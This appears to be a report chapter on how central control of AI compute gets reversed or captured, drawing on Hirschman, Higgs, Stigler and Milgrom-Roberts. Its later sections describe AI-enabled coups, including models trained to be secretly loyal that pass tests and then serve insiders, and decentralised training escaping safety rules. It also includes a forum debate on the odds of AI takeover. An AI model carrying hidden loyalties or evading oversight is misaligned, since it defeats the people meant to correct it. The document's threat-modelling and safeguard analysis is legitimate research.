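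Claimants with their own capacity can leave central control. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman describes two active responses to a disappointing organisation. People can stay and complain, which he calls "voice", or take their business elsewhere, which he calls "exit". He built his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* on this distinction.

For compute, a claimant should leave when

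own supply − cost of leaving > allotted share

with all three measured by what they are worth to the claimant. Suppose ten laboratories share 10,000 chips equally. One of them could rent 1,400 chips elsewhere with the money it pays into the pool, but moving its data and rewriting its software would cost it as much work as 300 chips do in a year. (These numbers are invented.) Leaving is worth 1,400 − 300 = 1,100 chips, more than its share of 1,000, so it should go.

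The laboratory may not have to leave. If the allocator believes its threat to do so, it can raise the laboratory's share to 1,101 chips by taking about 11 from each of the other claimants. Claimants therefore have a stronger voice when they can leave, though what they gain may come from those who cannot.

If rents rise by 60%, as they did for the H100 in the year to October 2026, the same money rents only 875 chips, and leaving is worth 575. The allocator could then cut the laboratory's share almost to that level before the laboratory left. Being able to leave therefore protects a laboratory least when the shortage is worst, which is also when an allocator has the most power to abuse.

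Exit also doesn't necessarily end central control. Google kept its pool of chips after researchers left over compute. Hirschman warned in his 1970 book that exit can weaken voice, because the people who leave first are often those who would have complained most effectively. Exit works better when the people leaving take away something the centre needs. Intelsat's customers could switch to cables and take their money with them, and its own managers came to favour privatisation.

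### The ratchet

Robert Higgs, an economic historian, argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to where it would have been without the crisis. He called this a "ratchet". Suppose an agency's budget is 100 and, without a crisis, would grow 3% a year to about 116 after five years. If a crisis lifts it to 300 and it falls back to 140 by the fifth year, the ratchet is 24 (140 minus 116). If it falls to 110, there is no ratchet, although the budget is larger than before the crisis.

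Higgs found this pattern in several common measures of the size of government, but much of his evidence concerns legal powers. A 1917 law let the president control dealings in gold and foreign currency during the First World War. Franklin Roosevelt used it in March 1933 to close the banks, the first step in taking the country off the gold standard. In 1918 a wartime labour board supported workers' right to organise, and Congress wrote nearly the same right into laws in 1933 and 1935. Econlib also cites New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War.

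He gives two main reasons. First, controls hide costs, since a government that orders a mill to serve it first doesn't have to raise taxes to outbid other customers. Second, people get used to controls as officials learn to run them better, some businesses profit from them, and the disasters that opponents predicted mostly don't happen.

Durevall and Henrekson (2010) tested the idea on government spending in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*, using data from Sweden and Britain going back to the early nineteenth century. They found some sign of a ratchet between the world wars, though apparently a short-lived one. The evidence was stronger for Britain after 1948, but there the ratchet came from fast spending growth in good years, not from recessions. They concluded that the ratchet isn't a general cause of government growth. Tyler Cowen, quoted in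 Bet On It's *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered*, points out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy.

Higgs replied in History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008) that his thesis concerns the scope and power of government as well as its spending, so such critics measure the wrong thing. He also never claimed a law that holds in every country. He cites, for example, the young officials who served in Washington during the Second World War and took the contacts and attitudes they formed there into later careers in foreign policy. This is a fair answer to Durevall and Henrekson, but it makes his thesis hard to refute, because almost any crisis leaves people with memories and contacts.

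The allocation cases fit his version better than the spending version. When the wartime controls on railways and metals ended, officials kept the legal authority or the knowledge needed to restore them, and they brought back metal rationing in 1951. A government that had taken control of compute might likewise return every chip but keep the register of who owns them, the legal definitions and the trained staff, which would make the next takeover much quicker.

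### Whether sunset clauses work

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date or after a set event unless someone renews it. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance*, noted that interest in temporary laws was growing but few empirical studies of them existed. Much of the evidence comes from counterterrorism, where legislators have often renewed powers with little debate.

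Britain's 2001 terrorism act let ministers detain foreign suspects indefinitely. Its main powers were to expire after 15 months, but the minister could extend them for a year at a time, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament*. University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* reports that four members spoke when the House of Lords debated renewing the detention powers in 2003, including the minister who had proposed the renewal. It also reports that only 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate in 2006 on renewing the law that replaced those powers, and that procedure often limits such debates to an hour and a half.

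Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, is more optimistic about sunset clauses. Lauenroth argues that the need to renew Section 702, which lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies, made Congress deliberate. But Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, so the example is evidence that sunsets improve debate, not that they end powers. Lauenroth also thinks an expiry date would almost certainly have narrowed the 2001 law that authorised force against terrorists. That is plausible but can't be checked, because the law had no expiry date.

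A sunset clause may even help a harsh power pass, because doubtful legislators can tell themselves it is temporary. They can then find it awkward to oppose renewal. De Vries and Molloy, in *From anti-terrorism legislation to COVID emergency laws*, conclude that sunsets can restore accountability only if the review before renewal is thorough and based on evidence.

Some powers lapse under sunset clauses. Most of Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, which the government could extend by six months, according to the University of Edinburgh. Most of the temporary powers ended on schedule in March 2022, when ministers no longer wanted them. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, but has kept renewing the Act's priority ratings, which the Pentagon uses constantly. Sunset clauses seem to end powers that people no longer use. A power to allocate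 scarce chips would have many users, including those who receive the most chips, so a sunset clause might not end it.

### The commitment problem

An allocator may sincerely promise to return its power and still break the promise later. If holding the power makes the allocator harder to remove, the promise becomes less reliable every year. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Suppose an allocator would gain 10 units by keeping its power after the agreed date. The claimants could punish it by withholding money, staff and cooperation, a loss of 15 units today. But as they come to depend on the allocator, the punishment they can inflict shrinks by 20% a year, to 12 units after one year and 9.6 after two. A promise to return the power is therefore credible for one year but not for two. Claimants who foresee this should refuse the two-year deal, even if central control would benefit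 everyone for those two years.

Controlling steel didn't help the War Production Board keep control of it, but compute might be different, because an allocator can use it to train AI that improves the allocator's planning, cyber defences and influence over public opinion. The claimants' own models fall behind in the meantime, and their engineers leave. The punishment in the example might then shrink by 20% a month. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the ways advanced AI could permanently damage humanity's future.

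One reply is that chips age, so an allocator has to keep buying new ones, and their makers can refuse to sell. Compute for the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If that continued elsewhere, an allocator cut off from new chips would have a fifth of the leader's compute after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Kryś, Sharma and Egan likewise expect restrictions on chip sales to remain useful, because developers will still need large numbers of chips even as better training methods change how they can use them.

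This gives suppliers real leverage over an allocator that has competitors, but less over a single project that has absorbed all the others, because nobody else would have a large cluster ready for the new chips. Old chips keep working, and an allocator that only wants to stay in power may not need the newest. Suppliers would also have to give up their biggest customer and possibly defy their own government's orders. Withholding chips takes a year or more to hurt the allocator, so it can't help much if the allocator's AI gives it a decisive advantage within months.

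### Cheaper models and scattered chips

Claimants may have better ways to leave an AI allocator than shippers had to leave the railways. One is to switch to a more efficient model. If a new model does the same work with a tenth of the compute, a claimant can run ten times as many agents on its own chips and may not need the pool. If the model's weights are public, nobody can stop the claimant from using it. This option is good enough for ordinary work but much less useful to a claimant competing at the frontier, because the allocator can run the same model on far more chips.

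The other way to end central control is decentralised training, in which many owners contribute chips to train a model and no central organisation is in charge. Kryś and colleagues distinguish this from distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites. Distributed training does not end central control, and it can strengthen an allocator by letting it combine sites that would be too small separately. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a single 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, though it expects developers to build bigger individual sites first.

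Slow connections hamper decentralised training. Normally, every copy of a model in training exchanges updates after each batch of data. For a model with 671 billion weights, one exchange would take about eight days at a typical home upload speed, and training needs about 235,000 exchanges, which would take roughly 5,000 years. Developers avoid this delay by letting each computer work alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary. Epoch AI reports that this can cut communication 500-fold with little loss of quality, but the loss grows with the number of participants. With 10,000 participants, a run might need six times as much computing for the same result.

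Two runs in 2026 show what is possible:

| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text | 1.1 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Who could contribute | Anyone with at least eight B200 chips | Anyone, mostly with consumer GPUs |
| Approximate computing operations | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²² |

The last row uses a standard estimate of six operations per weight per token. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but did worse on several tests of common sense. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so the Covenant model matches a centrally trained model about three years old. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes the smaller run, which took 40 days and used 330 contributors' machines. Each contributor held only one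 part of the model, so none of them could take the whole model.

Both runs still used far less compute than frontier training runs. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralised ones. Compute for decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, so the gap would close in five or six years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because contributors would have to assemble an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have trained a model the size of GPT-4 in about 100 days, but not one of today's frontier models.

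These networks also have their own weak points. Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, and a validator chose whose work counted in each round. A government could pressure Cloudflare or the validator. Contributors also have to send their updates on time. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, simulated their company's method on a single GPU and say quality falls sharply when fewer than about 60% of updates arrive before the deadline. Their results don't follow this pattern exactly, since one run with 22% did better than another with 50%, but the best runs all had high participation.

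For now, decentralised training lets a university or a small company leave central control if it wants its own mid-sized model, but a frontier developer can't credibly threaten to use it. If decentralised training catches up with centralised training, it will also let developers escape safety rules. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralised network might have no off switch. That would protect claimants from a bad allocator, but it would also prevent a good allocator from stopping a dangerous training run.

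### Terms that keep reversal possible

A plan for ending central control should be in place before the allocator gets the chips, because participants have weak options for leaving and promises to return control become less reliable over time. A sunset clause should name a calendar date, since an event such as a peace treaty may never happen. Each power should expire separately, so that legislators who want to keep a veto on dangerous training don't have to renew the quotas as well. Past renewals received little debate, which suggests setting aside time for the renewal vote and giving the evidence to a reviewer who doesn't work for the allocator. A limit on the number of renewals would help too, although a later legislature could repeal it.

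Claimants should also keep some chips of their own, which they can do without losing much of the saving from pooling. The 16 teams in the earlier pooling example use about 1,000 chips each and need a shared pool of 18,400. If each team owns 250 chips outright, it will have work for all of them in more than 99% of weeks, so the shared pool can shrink to 14,400 with almost no change in the total number of chips. However, the company can no longer put more than 14,400 chips on one training run without asking the teams. The 250 chips wouldn't let a team match its old share, but they would let it keep its engineers, software and supplier contracts, which would make leaving easier.

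Whoever decides the shares shouldn't also run the data centres, because an allocator with its own operators can ignore the law and refuse to step down. An independent operator can follow the law and carry out the new division. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a similar separation of powers for AI governance as a whole. The drawback is delay when misbehaving agents have to be stopped within minutes, so the operator should be able to stop work without permission, but not to reassign the freed chips.

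Finally, the allocator can practise giving chips back. The Royal Navy had to wait almost two years for its aircraft because it wasn't ready to run them. A compute allocator could return 5% of the pool to claimants for one month each year and let them run it with their own staff and access keys. This would interrupt some work, and the allocator might behave well in rehearsals but badly at the final handover. But if it finds excuses not to return even 5%, the claimants learn this while they can still act.

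## How central control is captured

An allocator that keeps finding reasons not to return chips may want to keep its power, or it may be serving someone who benefits from its continued control. Claimants can win its favour, suppliers it depends on can steer it, and a political superior can redirect it. The people who run it can also use the chips or agents for themselves.

### Favoured claimants

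The best-known explanation of how claimants win is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. People now call this idea "regulatory capture", although Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

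Stigler's argument depends on who has enough at stake to follow a rule closely. A company that stands to gain millions from a rule will pay for lobbyists and campaign contributions. A voter who stands to lose a few dollars won't study the rule, because the loss is too small to justify the effort. Politicians need votes and money, so the company has more to offer them. According to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Stigler also drew on the economist Mancur Olson's point that a small group can organise more easily than a large one.

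Suppose a government allocator is considering a rule that moves 1,000 chips from 2,000 small laboratories to five large companies. A chip is worth $20,000 a year to a laboratory, about what an H100 cost to rent in March 2026, but only $15,000 to a company. (The other numbers are invented.) The laboratories lose $20 million and the companies gain $15 million, so the rule causes a net loss of $5 million. But each laboratory loses only $10,000. If studying the rule and objecting to it takes $12,000 of staff time, a laboratory does better to stay silent, even if its objection were certain to succeed. Each company gains $3 million, so any of them could spend $1 million lobbying for the rule and still gain $2 million if it passes. The laboratories could raise $1 million by paying $500 each, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

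Stigler also explained why an industry might want rules instead of cash. Limits on oil imports cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. Stigler argued that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner. A subsidy that start-ups could also claim might likewise appeal less to a large AI company than a rule that lets only established developers apply for chips.

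The biggest companies don't always get the most, though. Under the 1959 oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. A captured chip allocator might therefore give generous shares to many small firms with allies in the legislature.

### How well the theory fits

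Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. He expected states to allow heavier trucks where many farmers owned them, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. He also expected higher limits where roads were better.

For four-wheel trucks, data from 48 states fitted all three predictions, and the three factors together explained half the variation in weight limits. Where the average rail journey was 100 miles longer, the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher, other things equal. For six-wheel trucks, the factors explained only a quarter of the variation, and the link with road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance.

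States with long rail journeys differ from others in many ways, so these correlations are only moderate evidence of railway influence. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are harder to explain without it. Both states limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. But no single group controlled the limits everywhere. Farmers wanted high limits, railways wanted low ones, and each tended to do better where it had more at stake.

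Stigler's second test gives the theory much less support. He looked at when states began to license 11 occupations, including barbers, dentists and lawyers. He expected earlier licensing where an occupation was larger and more concentrated in cities, because its members would have more votes and could organise more easily. Only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, though all nine were in the direction he expected. He called the results "not robust" and thought crude data might be part of the reason.

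One of Stigler's examples later became a counterexample, because the regulator lost its power after protecting its industry for 40 years. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, hadn't admitted a new major airline since its creation in 1938. In 1978 Congress voted to phase out the board's control over routes and fares, over the opposition of most large airlines. One ProMarket essay lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) says regulation is worse than the problem it addresses in some cases but not all.

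### The cost of lobbying inside an organisation

Attempts to influence an allocator cause losses even when they fail. In *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988), Milgrom and Roberts start from the fact that people who have the information an organisation needs often have a stake in its decision. They may distort what they report, and they spend time on persuasion that they could have spent on their work. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) call these losses "influence costs". They include the wasted effort, the bad decisions made when persuasion succeeds, and whatever the organisation does to limit persuasion.

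A standard model of contests, from the economist Gordon Tullock, gives an idea of how large the wasted effort can be. Suppose n teams compete for extra chips worth V, and a team's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If it spends x and the others together spend Y, its expected gain is

xV/(x + Y) − x

which is largest when YV/(x + Y)² = 1. If all the teams are alike, Y = (n − 1)x, so each team spends

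x = V(n − 1)/n²

With ten teams and 100 chips worth $2 million in total, each team spends $180,000. Together they spend $1.8 million, or 90% of what the chips are worth. Two teams would together spend 50%. The model probably exaggerates the waste, because it treats all persuasion as useless, while a well-argued proposal can help a company choose the right project.

Milgrom and Roberts describe three remedies. An organisation can limit who has access to decision-makers, favour people who do well at productive work, or pay staff to direct their effort where it is useful. They conclude that an efficient organisation would use pay this way only as a last resort. But the other two have drawbacks for compute. A committee that refuses to hear from teams misses what they know, and one that rewards recent results will neglect research that takes years, which is already a complaint at Google.

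Milgrom's *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities* (1988) recommends giving managers less discretion when a decision matters a lot to the staff but little to the organisation. A company with ten equally promising experiments and enough chips for one could draw lots. Nobody would gain by lobbying, and the company would lose nothing.

### Suppliers the allocator can't replace

An allocator can also become dependent on the company that sells it chips or models. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of a firm that rents a computer and pays for software and training that would be much less useful on any other machine. The supplier then knows that the firm can lose a lot by switching.

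For a compute allocator, capture by a supplier might happen like this:

1. The allocator buys one company's chips because they are the best available.
2. Its engineers write software for those chips, so switching becomes expensive.
3. It asks the supplier for advice on what to buy next, since the supplier's engineers know the system best.
4. The supplier suggests technical requirements that only its own products meet.
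5. The allocator imposes those requirements on claimants, and refuses chips to teams that want to use a rival's software.

Suppose a rival's equipment would cost $100 million a year, and switching would cost another $60 million, spread over three years. The current supplier can then charge up to $120 million a year before the allocator would save money by leaving. The allocator is a victim of this overcharging, so it becomes capture only in the last two steps, when the allocator uses its power over claimants to benefit the supplier. Stigler's reasoning applies here too, because each of a few suppliers may have billions at stake, while each claimant pays only a small part of the extra cost.

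Suppliers can also provide the allocator's staff. In 1944, executives on loan to the War Production Board opposed an early return to civilian production, and delay also suited many large contractors. The Railroad Administration had tried to prevent such conflicts by making its regional directors give up their company posts. An AI allocator could do the same, but it would still have to recruit from a small industry, and many of the experts it hired would expect to work there again.

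### A political superior

A president or minister may be able to redirect an allocator without breaking the law, by appointing a loyal head who declares some project a national priority and moves it to the front of the queue. Outsiders can't easily prove favouritism if the allocator's purpose is vague or its criteria are secret, which was also a complaint about the White House's influence over access to new AI models in 2026.

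Staff can still limit what a superior does by refusing an order, leaking it or resigning. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how AI could remove that limit. Someone who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate. If AI systems more capable than people did those jobs and were loyal to one leader, that leader would no longer need to persuade anyone.

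Replacing people with agents also makes a plot easier to hide. Suppose each human participant independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. With 1,000 participants, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. With ten people and a fleet of obedient agents, it is about 90%. A central allocator can assign agents to many ministries at once, so whoever controls it could replace much of the workforce quickly.

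### Insiders who use the resource for themselves

An insider can capture a small part of a pool. For example, an engineer who runs the cluster might use some of its chips for her own start-up. In the earlier example of 16 teams sharing 18,400 chips, total demand typically varies by about 1,200 chips from week to week. A theft of 300 chips wouldn't stand out in the totals, but a record of individual jobs would reveal it if someone other than the engineer kept that record.

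Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar focus on much more powerful insiders. The leaders of an AI project could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. It would behave normally in tests, then help those leaders once it had an important job, such as controlling military robots. If companies used the model to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. Forethought's note on a single AI project adds that secret loyalties would probably be harder to detect in such a project.

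Insiders might not need a hidden loyalty if they alone could use the best models. A small group with exclusive access to superhuman ability in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking could build up its power until it was ready to seize control. An allocator's staff could arrange such access by delaying approval for everyone else, and they might have a plausible safety reason for the delay.

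### Safeguards against a seizure of power, and objections

*AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers set and enforce rules against misuse, including by their own leaders, and audit models for secret loyalties. Developers should also share their strongest systems with several parties so that no group has sole access. Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Forethought's note suggests further limits on a single project, such as on its right to earn money, buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians.

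Some of these safeguards have drawbacks. Sharing a powerful model with more people gives criminals more chances to get it. A project could limit this risk by sharing the model only with a few bodies that don't answer to its leaders, such as a court or a legislature's auditors, but those bodies would need staff who can use it. Rules that make AI refuse illegal orders work badly when people dispute who the legitimate authority is, as they often do during a coup.

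A different objection, raised in a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, is that preventing a human takeover might leave more room for AI to take over by itself. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover and an 80% chance of no takeover without human plots. If a 10% chance of a human takeover reduces both in proportion, they fall to 18% and 72%. Stopping the human plots would then raise the chance of an AI takeover by two percentage points.

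One commenter replied that human plots would mostly occur where nobody would otherwise have taken over. Plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it while it did so, which would give a misaligned system an excellent opportunity to act for itself. The reply is persuasive for plots that replace most human staff, but weaker for a leader who keeps many loyal people and uses AI only to plan.

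The attack on Hugging Face is some reason to think plotters couldn't rely on today's agents, but a plotter who misjudges an agent's loyalty could still do enormous damage. The argument about replacing people needs fewer assumptions than the one about secret loyalties, which requires a hidden instruction to survive testing and later training.

### Who can see what the allocator does

All four kinds of capture are easier when nobody outside the allocator can see how it uses its power. Overseers need different records to detect each:

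| Who captures the allocator | Records that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Claimants | Every request and grant, with reasons for exceptions |
| Suppliers | Competing bids, and where the allocator's staff worked before |
| A political superior | Written instructions from above, and the names of those who carried them out |
| Insiders | Logs of every job and every change to a model, kept by someone who doesn't run the machines |

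The overseers also need enough people to read the records. In October 2026 GAO reported that a Pentagon office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority and that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

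GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KIOS's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a reprint of an NPR article. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and give the council a charter, but hadn't done either by 22 October.

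In November it also became harder to find out who runs the Pentagon's AI work. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the department's main AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, had removed most leadership details from its website. The site names only the head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy. Spokespeople wouldn't say who was in charge of the Maven Smart System, a widely used command platform built by Palantir. An anonymous source said that the previous director had left that job and that several other senior posts were vacant.

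These reports show that outsiders can't easily see who runs the office, but they don't show that it has been captured. Vacancies and an incomplete website are common during a reorganisation, and neither report says that anyone used the office's power for a narrow group. Still, if a supplier did gain too much influence over Maven, outsiders wouldn't know which official to question.

### How capture affects reversal

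Capture gives claimants who lose out a reason to leave and favoured ones a reason to defend central control. Suppose ten laboratories each pay for 1,000 chips in a shared pool, and each could get the equivalent of 800 by leaving. With equal shares, they all stay. If three of them capture the allocator and take 1,700 chips each, the other seven get 700 each and should leave. The pool then shrinks to the 3,000 chips that the three pay for, and they get 1,000 each again.

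More careful captors would give the other seven laboratories just enough chips to keep them from leaving. If those seven get 801 chips each, or 5,607 in total, the three favoured laboratories get about 1,464 each. In a shortage, leaving is worth less, so the captors could take even more.

Departures can also strengthen the captors. If the ten laboratories choose the allocator's head by majority vote, the seven excluded ones can replace a head who favours the other three. But if five of the seven leave, the favoured three can outvote the remaining two and keep the head in place, though they have fewer chips to share.

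If the captors had been careful, a return to equal shares before anyone leaves would take 464 chips from each favoured laboratory and give each excluded one only 199. The favoured laboratories therefore have more reason to lobby, as Stigler would expect. An expiry date doesn't remove this advantage, but it lets the excluded laboratories know when the vote will come, so they can organise for it instead of watching the allocator all the time.
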